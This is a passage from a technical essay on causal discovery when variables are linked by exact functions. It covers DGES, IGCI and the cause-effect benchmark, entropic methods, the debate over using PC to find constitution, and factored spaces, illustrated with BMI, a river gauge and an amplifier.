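where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the parents determine the variable, σ² should be zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity. On a computer, σ² is instead some tiny rounding error. With 1,000 patients, the difference between an error of 10⁻³⁰ and one of 10⁻³² changes the score by about 2,300 points, while an extra link costs only 6.9 points at λ = 1. Rounding errors would therefore decide the result. Li and colleagues replace log σ² with log(σ² + ξ) for a small constant ξ, which makes all sufficiently small errors count the same. For nonlinear relations they use a score that measures how well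 a kernel regression predicts held-out data.

### What the theorem covers

Li and colleagues divide the links of a graph into those inside a deterministic cluster, those among the remaining variables, and those that connect the two, which they call the bridge set. Their theorem covers the remaining variables and the bridge set. It states that DGES recovers both up to Markov equivalence, given unlimited data, if these conditions hold:

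- the Markov condition, the sparsest Markov representation assumption and non-deterministic faithfulness;
- for every variable outside the clusters, the number of its direct causes (or undirected neighbours) in a minimal cluster is smaller than the size of that cluster minus one.

The BMI cluster has three members, so an outside variable may depend on only one of them if the sparsest graph is to be unique. To see why, let b, w and h be the logarithms of BMI, weight and height, so that b = w − 2h. If an outcome equals αb + βh plus noise, substituting for b gives αw + (β − 2α)h, and substituting for h gives (α − β/2)b + (β/2)w. In general all three formulas have two terms and fit equally well, so no search can choose between them. If the outcome depends on BMI alone, β is zero and the first formula has one term, while the formula in weight and height still has two, so the sparsest graph is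 unique.

Ties are still possible under the size condition. If muscle and other tissue burned the same amount of energy per kilogram, energy would depend only on their sum, which is weight minus fat. Links to weight and fat would then explain energy as well as the true links. The theorem excludes this case because it violates non-deterministic faithfulness.

The knee example is more troubling because DGES returns the wrong class without any sign of a problem. The true graph has five links, three inside the cluster and one each from height and weight to knee wear. Attaching the wear to BMI needs only four, so the true class is not the sparsest. The doctor's referrals and the knee wear can have exactly the same distribution, so whether DGES is right depends entirely on whether the true class is the sparsest. Preferring the sparsest graph means preferring a summary, such as BMI, to its terms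 whenever the summary carries enough information. That is reasonable for referrals, because a doctor can read BMI from a chart, but much less so for wear in a joint, which height and weight affect directly.

### A variable, its exact summary and an effect

Now suppose the clinic's software shows a flag when BMI is 30 or more. The doctor refers 80% of flagged patients and 10% of the others. BMI plays the part of X, the flag is its exact summary Y, and the referral is the effect Z. Two graphs fit:

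- BMI → Flag → Referral, if the doctor reacts to the flag;
- Flag ← BMI → Referral, if the doctor ignores the flag and applies the same cut-off to the number.

As with the gauge, the lamp and the log, both graphs satisfy the Markov condition with two links, and no graph with fewer links does. Because the two graphs belong to different equivalence classes, the sparsest Markov representation assumption is false whichever graph is true, and exact search cannot identify which variable acts on the referral. Li and colleagues accept this in their appendix, where a variable outside a two-member cluster can attach to either member. Their theorem's size condition also excludes this case. For a cluster of two, the number of direct causes must be less than one, so the theorem doesn't cover any variable that depends on the cluster.

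The tie arises only when the summary contains everything relevant. If the doctor's referral rate rose steadily with BMI, the fork would be the single sparsest graph, as it was for the fisherman who used every level of the gauge. The data can therefore show that the doctor uses more than the flag, but never that the doctor uses the flag itself.

Exact search can delete the link from a flag to an outcome it really affects. Suppose the referral rate rises steadily with BMI and also jumps at 30 because doctors notice the flag. The true graph then has a third link, from the flag to referral. But BMI determines the flag, so a graph in which only BMI affects referral can reproduce both the rise and the jump. Exact search chooses this graph because it has one link fewer.

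Some scores do break the tie, but for a bad reason. Li and colleagues' linear score counts links, whereas the usual Bayesian information criterion for discrete data counts parameters. The river gauge has four levels, so the chain through the lamp needs nine parameters: three for the level, four for the lamp given the level, and two for the log given the lamp. The fork needs eleven, because the log has a separate probability at each level. With 1,000 nights of data, the two extra parameters lower the fork's score by 6.9 points. The search would therefore almost always return the chain, even when the watchman reads the gauge and has never seen the lamp, because the lamp has fewer states than the gauge.

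An experiment could settle the matter, since the clinic can switch the flag on or off. It cannot change BMI without changing height or weight. In *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints*, Lippe, Cohen and Gavves (2021) make the stronger claim that only interventional data can identify deterministic variables.

### Simulations and real data

Li and colleagues tested DGES on random graphs that had as many links as variables and one or two minimal clusters of at least three variables. They compared it with GES, exact search by A* and their own implementation of Glymour's procedure. For linear models, they varied the number of variables from 8 to 16 with 500 observations, and the number of observations from 100 to 2,000 with 8 variables. For nonlinear models, they varied the number of variables from 6 to 10 with 100 observations, and the number of observations from 50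 to 250 with 6 variables. They ran each setting with 10 random seeds. They scored only the bridge set, using the number of wrong links, precision, recall and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

A* and DGES generally did best, followed by GES and then Glymour's procedure. The running time of A* rose rapidly with the number of variables, much faster than that of DGES. Li and colleagues also tried GRaSP, a greedy search for sparse graphs, on linear models, where it did slightly better than GES but worse than DGES. On linear data without exact relations, DGES was as accurate as GES and took slightly longer, which suggests that the first phase of DGES did not find false clusters.

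These results support using exact search, but they are not a hard test. A graph with 8 variables and 8 links has few links in its bridge set, so ten seeds provide limited evidence. The simulations also contain no clusters of two, where the tie between chain and fork would appear. The comparison with Glymour's procedure is weak because Li and colleagues' version drops a variable from the known set when its covariance with another exceeds 0.9. This pairwise check can miss a relation like BMI, in which two variables together determine a third.

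The first real data set came from clinical trials that measured how people's bodies process drugs. The raw database had over 200 variables and 200,000 samples, with many missing values. Li and colleagues kept 32 variables and 4,194 samples. With the nonlinear score, DGES found three minimal clusters:

- height, weight and BMI;
- the elimination rate of the drug, its clearance and its volume of distribution, where the rate is clearance divided by volume;
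- the elimination rate and the half-life, where the rate is ln 2 divided by the half-life.

All three are correct. The links between these clusters and the other variables are harder to judge, because nobody knows the true graph. Li and colleagues call some of the links, such as one between age and medication, more reasonable than those from the linear version. *Bridging probability and determinism* (2024), an article from their university, MBZUAI, says that other approaches would lose the links between the clusters and the remaining variables. This should be true of PC, but in Li and colleagues' own results GES keeps many of them.

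Inside the BMI cluster, DGES returned weight → BMI and weight → height, with no link between height and BMI. Li and colleagues note that the method cannot identify this part of the graph. The output also contradicts the formula that DGES detected in its first phase. Without a link between them, height and BMI must be independent given some set of other variables, and here that set must include weight. But once weight is known, height determines BMI exactly.

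The second data set was a sample of 3,000 people from the US census, with five variables: age, sex, occupation, annual income and adjusted annual income. Adjusted income is income times a constant for the year, so these two variables form a cluster.

| Method | Links returned | Number |
|---|---|---|
| DGES | Sex → Occupation ← Income; Adjusted → Income; Sex → Adjusted ← Age | 5 |
| GES | Occupation → Sex; Occupation – Adjusted; Income – Adjusted; Adjusted – Age; Income → Sex ← Adjusted | 6 |
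| PC | Sex → Occupation ← Age; Income – Adjusted | 3 |

PC disconnects both income variables from all the others, as expected. GES redundantly links sex to both, and three of its arrows point into sex, which is absurd. The DGES graph is clearly the best of the three. But it connects occupation to income, and sex and age to adjusted income, and this division is meaningless because the two income variables differ only by a constant factor. Moving the occupation link to adjusted income would give a graph with the same number of links and the same fit.

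### Work since 2024

Newer search methods mostly do not address exact relations. *Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025), a successor to GES, still assumes that the data are Markov and faithful to some graph. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) weakens faithfulness to handle parity functions, such as whether the two coins match, rather than exact summaries. Li and colleagues had already argued that relaxations of this general kind fail when relations are exact. *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (August 2026) still lists the chain with an exact middle variable as a common way for faithfulness to fail.

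Another option is not to separate the members of a cluster. Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks*, describe a case in which two background variables are the sum and the difference of two others. If the two originals are normally distributed with equal variance, the sum and difference are independent even though the graph connects them, so PC can go wrong. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know the effect of a treatment, because they can adjust for the originals or draw all four variables as a single node. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* makes the related point that, in discovery, an exact relation inside a group of variables can violate faithfulness within the group without violating it between groups.

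In the clinic, this would mean merging height, weight, BMI and the flag into one variable, body size, with an arrow to the referral. The arrow is correct, and the tie is gone because the graph no longer has to show which measurement the doctor uses. To find that out, one needs either an experiment or stronger assumptions about the relations. Yang, Nafea and colleagues, for example, assume linear relations and non-Gaussian noise in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021). Loka Li told MBZUAI that the next aim for DGES is also to identify the structure inside clusters by adding assumptions.

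## Two quantities linked by an exact function: finding direction without noise

The heat from an electric heater is proportional to the square of the current. Let X be the current and Y the heat, each as a fraction of its maximum, so that Y = X². Anyone who knows one variable can compute the other, which makes them information-equivalent. Current causes heat, but the PC algorithm can only join X and Y with an undirected edge, because it has no third variable to condition on.

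Methods based on additive noise models use the noise to infer the causal direction between two variables. If Y = f(X) + E with E independent of X, X usually can't be written as a function of Y plus noise independent of Y. These methods don't help with the heater, where a function fits perfectly in both directions and leaves no noise to examine.

### Traces of the function in the effect

*Inferring deterministic causal relations* (Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) introduced information-geometric causal inference (IGCI), a method designed for exact, invertible relations. Instead of faithfulness, IGCI assumes that the distribution of the cause is unrelated to the function that produces the effect.

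Suppose the heater's dial is equally likely to be at any setting, so that the current X is uniform on 0 to 1. Half of all readings then have a current below 0.5 and therefore a heat Y below 0.25, so the heat readings cluster near zero. If heat were the cause, it would be a coincidence that its values cluster where √Y, the function from heat to current, is steepest.

IGCI measures this with the logarithm of the slope. For an increasing function f from the interval 0 to 1 onto itself, and a cause with density p, it assumes

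∫ p(x) log f′(x) dx ≈ ∫ log f′(x) dx.

Both sides are averages of the log slope. The left side weights each point by how often the cause takes that value, and the right side weights all points equally. The right side is never positive, because the average slope is 1 and an average of logarithms cannot exceed the logarithm of the average. It is zero only for a straight line. The weighted average should therefore be negative in the causal direction. In the other direction every slope is inverted, so the weighted average changes sign. The heater gives these values:

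- From current to heat, the slope is 2x. Its average logarithm is log 2 − 1 ≈ −0.307 on both sides, since X is uniform.
- From heat to current, the slope is 1/(2√y), which is also the density of Y. The weighted average is +0.307, but the unweighted average is −0.193.

IGCI therefore picks current as the cause. With real data, a program rescales both variables to the range 0 to 1, sorts the readings by x, and averages the logarithm of the ratio of each step in y to the corresponding step in x.

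*Justifying Information-Geometric Causal Inference* (Janzing, Steudel and colleagues, 2014) shows how to bound the probability of this coincidence. For twenty heat readings, the backward log slopes add up to about 20 × 0.307 ≈ 6.1. If heat were the cause and its values were uniformly distributed, the probability of a total at least this high would be at most e⁻⁶·¹, or about 0.2%.

IGCI fails when the cause is concentrated where the function is steep. In Daniušis and colleagues' simulations, with 1,000 points per run, it was right in all 100 runs for Y = X² when X had a bell-shaped distribution centred on 0, but wrong in all 100 when the distribution was centred on 1. For functions with several randomly placed steep stretches, it was right in 85% to 100% of noiseless runs, because a cause is unlikely to be concentrated on all the steep stretches.

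A deliberate choice can produce the same failure. Suppose someone sets the current so that every level of heat occurs equally often. The density of X is then 2x, the average forward log slope is +0.193, and IGCI wrongly picks heat as the cause. Janzing, Mooij and colleagues (2012) warn in *Information-geometric approach to inferring causal directions* that "intelligent design" of the input and the mechanism can violate their assumption, just as it can violate faithfulness. This is a serious limitation for modeling agents, because an agent that knows how its actions affect outcomes will consider those effects when choosing what to do.

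### The reference distribution

The uniform weighting on the right side of the formula is itself a choice. More generally, IGCI compares each variable with a reference density u that represents an unremarkable distribution. It computes

C = D(p_X‖u_X) − D(p_Y‖u_Y),

where D is relative entropy, a measure of how far a density lies from its reference. A negative C means that X is closer to its reference, and IGCI picks it as the cause. The data are the same in every row below, with X uniform and Y = X².

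| Reference for both variables | C | Inferred cause |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −0.307 | Current |
| Normal, with each variable's own mean and variance | −0.339 | Current |
| Density 1/(2√t) on 0 to 1 | +0.193 | Heat |

The third reference is the exact distribution of the heat, so the heat looks unremarkable and the current looks odd. Few people would choose it, but the data cannot show that it is wrong. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) says that one must decide on the reference in advance, and that the inference problem is not well defined without it.

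### The cause-effect pairs benchmark

Mooij and colleagues also assembled the standard test for two-variable methods. It originally had 100 pairs of variables, such as the altitude and mean temperature of weather stations, taken from 37 data sets. They used outside knowledge to justify the causal direction of each pair, and weighted the pairs so that each data set counted equally.

On a preliminary set of 51 pairs, Daniušis and colleagues reported that IGCI was 78% accurate with the uniform reference and 76% with the normal one. On the larger set, Mooij and colleagues found that its accuracy depended heavily on implementation details. With the uniform reference, adding noise with a standard deviation of one billionth reduced the original versions' accuracy to chance. Rounding is a likely reason, since it creates repeated values, which tiny noise splits into minute steps with extreme slopes.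 The original additive noise method was 63 ± 10% accurate. No method's result was statistically significant after correction for the 37 methods compared.

One of the best IGCI variants on the benchmark picks as the cause the variable with the larger standard deviation relative to its range. This rule gets the heater example wrong, because the ratio is 0.289 for current and 0.298 for heat. The rule's success on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence for the theory behind IGCI.

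Recent comparisons are not much more favourable. In *One Ruler*, Stienstra (2026) ran several methods on 102 pairs without tuning and required a direction for every pair. IGCI scored 66.1% with the uniform reference and 54.5% with the normal one. A simple method based on file compression scored 74.7%. SLOPE, which compares how concisely a regression describes the data in each direction, scored 77.2% on a slightly different set of 100 pairs. SLOPE's published figure of 82.4% excludes pairs for which it gave no direction. A neural network in *FoundCause* (2026) got 78 of 102 pairs right (76.5%), but its weighted accuracy was 68.4%.

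The benchmark has grown to 108 pairs, and *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) calls it the only widely accepted real data set for this problem. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) notes that causes in the benchmark are more often discrete than effects, so a method could gain accuracy just by detecting which variable takes fewer values. Most pairs are also noisy, so they hardly test IGCI on the exact relations it was designed for.

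Daniušis and colleagues' data on the Rhine are closer to that case, at least for neighbouring stations. The data are water levels at 22 German cities, where upstream levels affect downstream ones. IGCI with the uniform reference inferred the correct direction for 189 of 231 pairs (82%), but the pairs all come from the same 22 stations on one river, so they are far from independent tests.

### Why two linearly related variables stay undecided

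Suppose a weather station records each temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The two columns become identical when each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The log slope is then zero everywhere, and no statistic of the data can tell the columns apart. The same applies to any two variables with an exact linear relation, including income and adjusted income in the census data. A method should return "undecided" in these cases, but *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery* (Prakash, Xia and Erosheva, 2026) finds that many methods and software packages return a direction anyway.

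With more than two variables, linear relations can reveal causal directions. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (Yang and colleagues) models every variable as a weighted sum of independent hidden sources. A variable may receive a source directly or through its causes, and several variables may receive the same source directly, which allows for hidden common causes. The model mainly requires an effect to contain at least one source that its direct cause lacks. It therefore excludes the pair of Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures, because Fahrenheit contains no source that Celsius lacks.

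The two tributaries, with flows A and B and total C = A + B, do satisfy the requirement. Let s₁ and s₂ be the independent sources of A and B:

| | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

This table of weights is the mixing matrix. If the sources are not Gaussian, independent component analysis can recover it from data on A, B and C, up to the order and scale of its columns. The algorithm then works as follows.

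1. For each variable, list as candidate causes all variables whose sources form a strict subset of its own. For C, these are A and B.
2. Find a source that only one candidate receives directly, and divide its weight in the effect by its weight in that candidate. For A and C, this gives an effect of 1.
3. Subtract the effects found so far and repeat with the remaining candidates, solving a set of linear equations if none has a source of its own.
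4. Attribute whatever is left to sources that feed the variable directly. For C nothing is left, so C is an exact sum.

Yang and colleagues prove that two conditions are necessary and sufficient for a unique answer if the mixing matrix can be recovered and the coefficients do not cancel. The first, the unique components condition, prevents confusion between a cause and a shared source. If s₁ also reached C by a route that bypassed A, the division in step 2 would mix the two routes. So a source that identifies a candidate cause must not feed the effect directly, and a candidate without such a source must not share a direct source with the effect.

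The second condition, called the marriage condition after a theorem about matching, requires every group of candidate causes to contain at least as many different sources as variables. Suppose a mill's output M depends on the total flow C, plus noise s₃. Its candidate causes are A, B and C, but these three variables contain only two sources, so the condition fails. Because C = A + B, the expressions C + s₃ and A + B + s₃ are the same quantity, and the model cannot show whether the mill responds to the total or to the separate flows. If the mill depended on A alone, M would not contain s₂, which would rule out B and C as causes.

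The clinic's data fail at an earlier step because BMI contains no source that weight lacks. The logarithm of BMI is the logarithm of weight minus twice the logarithm of height, and since height affects weight, weight already contains the sources of both height and weight.

The model therefore replaces ordinary faithfulness with linearity, separable sources and a narrower rule against cancellation. This rule requires every source in a cause to also appear in the cause's descendants. Randomly drawn coefficients satisfy it with probability one, even when some relations are exact.

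Yang and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated systems of 5 to 10 observed variables, against four methods that assume each variable has noise of its own. The algorithm recovered the graph more accurately than those methods when variables lacked noise of their own, even in systems that violated the two conditions, and about as accurately otherwise. Its accuracy depended heavily on how well the program had recovered the mixing matrix. The conditions were most likely to hold in random models with many sources and few links. This is a drawback for systems with many exact relations, which have few sources for their number of variables.

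### Choosing the direction that needs less randomness

IGCI needs an invertible function, but the function from the river gauge's level to its lamp isn't invertible, since each lamp state corresponds to two levels. Daniušis and colleagues regard the direction as clear in such cases. *Entropic Causal Inference* (2016) gives a rule for categorical variables that supports this view. For each direction, one calculates how much randomness, independent of the supposed cause, must be added to produce the effect, then chooses the direction that needs less. The level determines the lamp state, so that direction needs none. Producing the level from the lamp state takes one bit, equivalent to a fair coin toss, so the rule selects the gauge as the cause.

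For the heater, neither direction needs randomness, so the rule gives a tie. The rule can also be wrong. Suppose a lock-keeper tosses a coin to choose low or high water, and the wind then determines which of two levels within that range the water reaches. The probabilities are the same as for the gauge and lamp, but the two-valued variable is now the cause, so the rule gives the wrong direction. Stienstra found this pattern with the compression method, which was right on every categorical pair with an exact many-to-one mechanism and wrong on every pair with a random one-to-many mechanism.

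In *Entropic Causal Inference: Graph Identifiability*, Compton, Greenewald and colleagues (2022) suggest that it may be better to compare the total entropy of the supposed cause and the extra randomness. For the gauge and the lamp, the totals are 2 + 0 bits and 1 + 1 bits, so they tie.

Their main result extends the method to whole graphs. They assume that each variable's noise has low entropy and that the functions are like random draws from all possible functions, rather than relying on faithfulness alone. If the variables have n states, the noise entropy must grow more slowly than log log n. This is a strict limit, since log log n is only about 2.6 for a million states. For large n, the entropy comparison then correctly orients, with high probability, any pair of a variable without causes and one of its descendants. Their peeling algorithm uses this comparison to find the variables without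 causes, conditions on them to find the next layer, and repeats.

The theorem does not cover exact relations because it requires each noise term to have on the order of n possible values, each with a probability of at least the order of 1/(n log n). When applied to the gauge, the lamp and the watchman's log, peeling makes the same mistake as PC. It correctly puts the gauge first, but then finds the lamp and the log independent given the level and leaves the log with no links.

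A second algorithm compares the total randomness that each possible graph requires. In simulations with three fully connected variables, where PC cannot orient any link, the algorithm recovered almost every arrow until the noise was close to its maximum. Results on eight standard networks were mixed: the true graph often required the least randomness of the orientations sampled for Alarm, but often the most for Insurance. Compton and colleagues gave every method the correct undirected links in these tests. With exact relations, finding those links is often the harder problem, and comparing totals does not solve it for the watchman. The total is the same whether he reads the lamp or the gauge, with 2 bits for the level, none for the lamp and 0.47 for his mistakes.

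## A mechanism and its parts: when wholes and parts share one graph

Philosophers of science call a relation constitutive when the parts fix the whole rather than cause it. The temperature of a simple gas such as helium depends on its atoms in this way. It is proportional to their average kinetic energy, so anyone who knows every atom's energy already knows the temperature. There is no further step in which the fast atoms make the gas hot, whereas a rising river does cause a warning lamp to switch on.

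Mechanisms made of components work the same way. The main example in *The PC Algorithm and the Inference to Constitution* is an amplifier with two transistors in a row. Suppose the input I is 2 volts. The first transistor doubles the signal to 4 volts, a gain A of 2 volts, and the second quadruples it to 16 volts, a gain B of 12 volts. The amplifier's total gain G is the sum of A and B, 14 volts. Both transistors are slightly noisy, but G has no noise beyond the noise in A and B.

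### Why parts and wholes make exact relations routine

An exact relation among purely causal variables needs a special explanation, such as a perfect timer or a computer, because most variables have unmeasured influences. But a whole and its parts are exactly related whenever the data include the whole and all the parts that matter to it. For example, an amplifier's total gain equals the sum of its transistors' gains, even if the amplifier is very bad.

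Leaving out a part would avoid the exact relation that threatens faithfulness when every part is listed, but it can make the Markov condition fail. For example, noise in the first transistor affects the second transistor's gain, the total gain and the distortion S in a loudspeaker further along. If nobody records A, it is a hidden common cause of all three, and the Markov condition will usually fail.

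### Gebharter's proposal

The philosopher Alexander Gebharter preferred the complete list. A whole supervenes on its parts if it cannot change unless they do, and Gebharter (2017), in *Causal Exclusion and Causal Bayes Nets*, argues that supervenience formally behaves like causation. In other work from the same year, Gebharter proposed finding constitutive relations with PC, in two steps:

1. Run PC on a set of variables that includes the whole, its parts, and other causes and effects.
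2. Sort the links using knowledge of what is located inside what. A link between a whole and one of its own parts is constitutive, and the other links are causal.

This would solve a problem for scientists, who often know the parts of a system without knowing which of them matter. An amplifier's casing, for example, is one of its parts but contributes nothing to the gain. Experiments can't easily identify the relevant parts, because nobody can change a whole while holding all its parts fixed, but PC needs only observations. The relevant parts are also analogous to deterministic direct causes, because once all of them are known, nothing else adds information about the whole.

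In *How PC Can Discover "Constitution"*, Glymour, Ramsey and Wang (2023) prove that the search can succeed in a simple setting. Suppose a compound is present in a sample exactly when all five of its ingredients are, and the ingredients occur independently of one another. PC then finds an arrow from each ingredient to the compound, for the same reason it found arrows from the two tributaries to their total flow. PC returned exactly this graph from 1,000 simulated cases.

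Gebharter recognised that chains of exact relations violate faithfulness, so he restricted the method to two levels, a whole and its immediate parts. An apparent violation remains, because the total gain G is constant given A and B, and so independent of both the input and the distortion. Gebharter answers that wholes have no detectable causes or effects of their own. If the causal arrows run only from the input to the transistors and from the transistors to the distortion, the graph does imply that G is independent of everything else given A and B.

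### Why two levels are still too many

Casini and Baumgartner object that most philosophers who write about mechanisms, and most social and biomedical scientists, think that wholes do have causes and effects. But their main objection applies even if Gebharter is right about this. G is the sum of A and B, so G and B determine A, and G and A determine B. PC therefore finds that each transistor's gain is independent of the input and the distortion, and deletes links that Gebharter's view includes in the true graph. The resulting graph violates even the Markov condition.

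These independences hold for any pair of transistors, so the argument that causal effects rarely cancel gives no reason to expect faithfulness here. Besides sums, the problem arises for any function whose inputs can each be recovered from the output and the other inputs, such as a product of non-zero numbers.

Restricting the method to other functions wouldn't be enough. Suppose a person votes by raising at least one hand, and a committee's decision depends on the vote. If the person has voted and the left hand is up, the right hand could be up or down, so the sum's problem doesn't arise. But the hands are irrelevant to the decision once the vote is known, as is the vote once the hands are known. PC therefore disconnects the decision from the vote and both hands, just as it disconnected the watchman's log. Casini and Baumgartner also point out that nobody can know which function relates a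 whole to its constituents before finding out what the constituents are.

The two-level restriction can also violate the Markov condition. If a component inside a transistor affects two other measured variables, the restriction excludes that component from the data, making it a hidden common cause.

### Two experiments with a simulated amplifier

These arguments show that PC can lose true links, but perhaps the links it does return are reliable. To find out, Casini and Baumgartner simulated 2,000 data sets of 10,000 observations each. In half of them G was an exact function of A and B, and in the other half G also had noise of its own. They chose conditions that otherwise suit PC:

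- Every relation was linear, with a random coefficient between −5 and 5, and all noise was Gaussian and independent.
- Three extra variables, one affecting each transistor and one affecting the distortion, created colliders that help PC orient links.
- The true graph followed Gebharter's view, with no causal arrows into or out of G.

The first experiment used Fisher's Z. The second used the same data with RCIT, a test that does not rely on partial correlations. The table shows averages over 1,000 data sets.

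| | Fisher's Z, G exact | Fisher's Z, G noisy | RCIT, G exact | RCIT, G noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True arrows that PC found | 68.8% | 58.7% | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| False links in PC's output | 25.0% | 8.2% | 26.8% | 20.3% |
| False arrows in PC's output | 29.7% | 11.6% | 30.0% | 24.1% |

With Fisher's Z, the exact relation tripled the share of false links. PC drew an arrow from the input to the total gain in 68.7% of the exact data sets, and from the total gain to the distortion in 71.5%. When G was noisy, each arrow appeared in less than 2% of the data sets. This happens because Fisher's Z divides by zero, so the result reflects a flaw in the test as much as one in Gebharter's idea. Someone who thinks that wholes have causes and effects would count these two arrows as correct.

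The results for the constituents themselves are worse. With Fisher's Z and an exact G, PC found the arrow from A to G in 76.4% of data sets but the one from B to G in only 13.5%, and it reversed the latter in 25.9%. When G was noisy, PC found the arrow from B to G in 61.6%.

RCIT handled the exact independences better, and the frequency of the arrow from the input to G fell to 7.8%. But PC recovered only about half of the true links, and a fifth of the links it reported were false even when G was noisy. The second experiment is therefore better evidence of RCIT's weakness on these data than of the effect of exact relations. In these experiments, PC did not reliably find constituents with either test, even in a small linear system with plenty of data.

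### Replies

Glymour and colleagues agree that PC fails on the amplifier. They add that anyone can defeat PC by introducing a variable that is a function of the others, and advise, "So don't do that." If an analyst knows that a variable is defined as a sum, a program can leave it out. This is sensible advice for causal discovery, but it doesn't help someone looking for the constituents of a whole, because the program would leave out the whole.

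They argue more broadly that composition is only partly deterministic. Glymour and Ramsey's example is bronze, which always contains copper, although copper often occurs without bronze. A single ingredient doesn't determine whether the compound is present, but in the simulation with five ingredients, the complete list does. If a detector responded to the compound, PC with perfect tests would disconnect the detector from everything else. Glymour and colleagues describe PC's ability to find a composite's effects as "chancy". They also conclude that PC cannot discover constitution from the kind of data Gebharter imagined, which contradicts their own proof.

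A project for NASA published in 2002 refutes Casini and Baumgartner's claim that nobody had used PC to discover constitution. The project used a simplified version of PC to compare the light reflected by rocks with a library of spectra from pure minerals. For 15 of 20 samples from the Mojave desert, PC agreed with experts about whether carbonates were present. In another test, an expert made only one mistake on the two most common carbonates but missed nearly all the others, while PC found many of the less common ones with few false positives. However, a rock's measured spectrum is not an exact function of the spectra in a library, so this success doesn't answer the objection about exact relations.

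Another response is to deny that the relation is exact. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, suggest that physical states might fix only the probabilities of mental states. They propose this to defend the idea that mental states have effects, rather than PC, but it would give the whole some noise of its own. That may be conceivable for minds, but it makes no sense for an amplifier, whose total gain cannot differ from the sum of its parts' gains. Very slight noise would not help PC either, as with the garden's nearly perfect timer.

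### A separate model for each level

The simplest way to avoid putting a whole and its parts in one graph is to leave out the whole. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, discuss a theory by Craver, Glennan and Povich on which a mechanism's constituents are whatever lies causally between its input and its output, so finding them is ordinary causal discovery. Baumgartner and Casini object that the theory turns constitution into a kind of causation and misses some parts. For example, a bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle in place, but pedalling has no effect on the bracket, so the bracket does not lie causally between pedalling and moving.

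Causal abstraction keeps the whole but puts it in a model of its own. The detailed model of the amplifier contains the input, A, B and the distortion, and the coarse model is I → G → S. A map connects them by adding A and B to get G. The map must also translate interventions. For every permitted intervention on the parts, two procedures must give the same probabilities for the coarse variables:

- intervene in the detailed model, then apply the map to the result;
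- translate the intervention, then carry it out in the coarse model.

For example, setting A to 2 and B to 12 translates into setting G to 14, as does setting both to 7. The coarse model makes only one prediction for G = 14, so the distortion must be the same in both cases. This holds if the distortion depends only on the total. But if, ignoring noise, S = A + 2B, the distortion is 26 in the first case and 21 in the second, and the abstraction fails. It would work if interventions always kept B six times as large as A, as in normal operation. Temperature is a much better abstraction, because a thermometer responds in almost the same way to nearly every arrangement of atoms with the same average energy.

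Neither model of the amplifier contains an exact relation, so the usual reasons for assuming faithfulness apply to each. But no graph contains both A and G, so one cannot use d-separation to ask whether A is still informative about the distortion once G is known, that is, whether only the total matters. Someone also has to supply the map, both here and in a later example where the detailed model describes a neural network.

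*Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms* (Kistler, 2025) recommends using experiments to build a purely causal model for each candidate part, then merging these models into one that also shows constitution. The merged model again contains both wholes and parts, so ordinary d-separation may not describe its independences correctly.

### Adding constraints to a single model

An ordinary structural causal model could include the assignment G := A + B. But setting G to 20 would delete that assignment and leave A at 2 and B at 12. No such amplifier could exist, because A and B add up to 14.

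Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2020) avoid this in *Beyond Structural Causal Models* with causal constraints models, which specify the interventions under which each equation still holds. A causal equation typically stops holding when someone sets its variable directly, but the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, holds under every intervention. If someone tries to set all three to incompatible values, the model correctly has no solution.

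If G = A + B always holds, setting G to 20 conflicts with the transistors' own equations, which still give a total of 14. One of those equations must give way. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, discuss the similar case of total cholesterol, which they treat as the sum of two types. They introduce an operation that disconnects a variable from its causal equation, so that the constraint can determine its value instead. In the amplifier, the result depends on which transistor one disconnects:

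| Disconnected variable | A | B | G | S = A + 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| A | 3.5 | 16.5 | 20 | 36.5 |

So "set the total gain to 20" is ambiguous until someone specifies how. Constraints make this ambiguity explicit and, unlike causal abstraction, keep the whole and its parts in one model. But neither paper provides a rule like d-separation for reading independences off such a model. Beckers and colleagues instead give axioms for reasoning about the results of interventions.

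D-separation, the extended rule for deterministic variables, fills only part of this gap, because it misses that when a total and all but one of its parts are known, the remaining part is known too. Factored spaces instead derive independences from the separate factors that determine all the variables, whether those variables describe wholes or parts.

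## Four states as two bits: how factored spaces represent exact relations

A factored space is a set of possible outcomes written as a product of independent factors. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the idea in 2021 under the name "finite factored sets". In an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), he said that the best part of Judea Pearl's theory of causal graphs does not allow exact relations, and that the part that allows them is much worse at inferring causes from data.

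The river gauge's four levels can be factored into two bits, one for whether the level is high (2 or 3) or low, and one for whether it is odd or even. Each combination of the two bits picks out exactly one level. By contrast, temperature and first letter do not factor the six-item menu that Rohin Shah describes in a newsletter summary of the theory, because two items, lasagna and lava cake, are both hot and begin with L.

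Garrabrant's first version starts with a set and splits it using such questions. The version that Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2024 starts with the factors and builds the set of outcomes as their product, so each outcome consists of one value for each factor. A variable is any function of the outcome. Each factor has its own probabilities, and the probability of an outcome is the product of the probabilities of its factor values.

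Three factors are enough for the gauge, the lamp and the watchman's log:

- H, the high bit, is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- L, the low bit, is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- N is 1 if the watchman makes a mistake, which has probability 0.1, and 0 otherwise.

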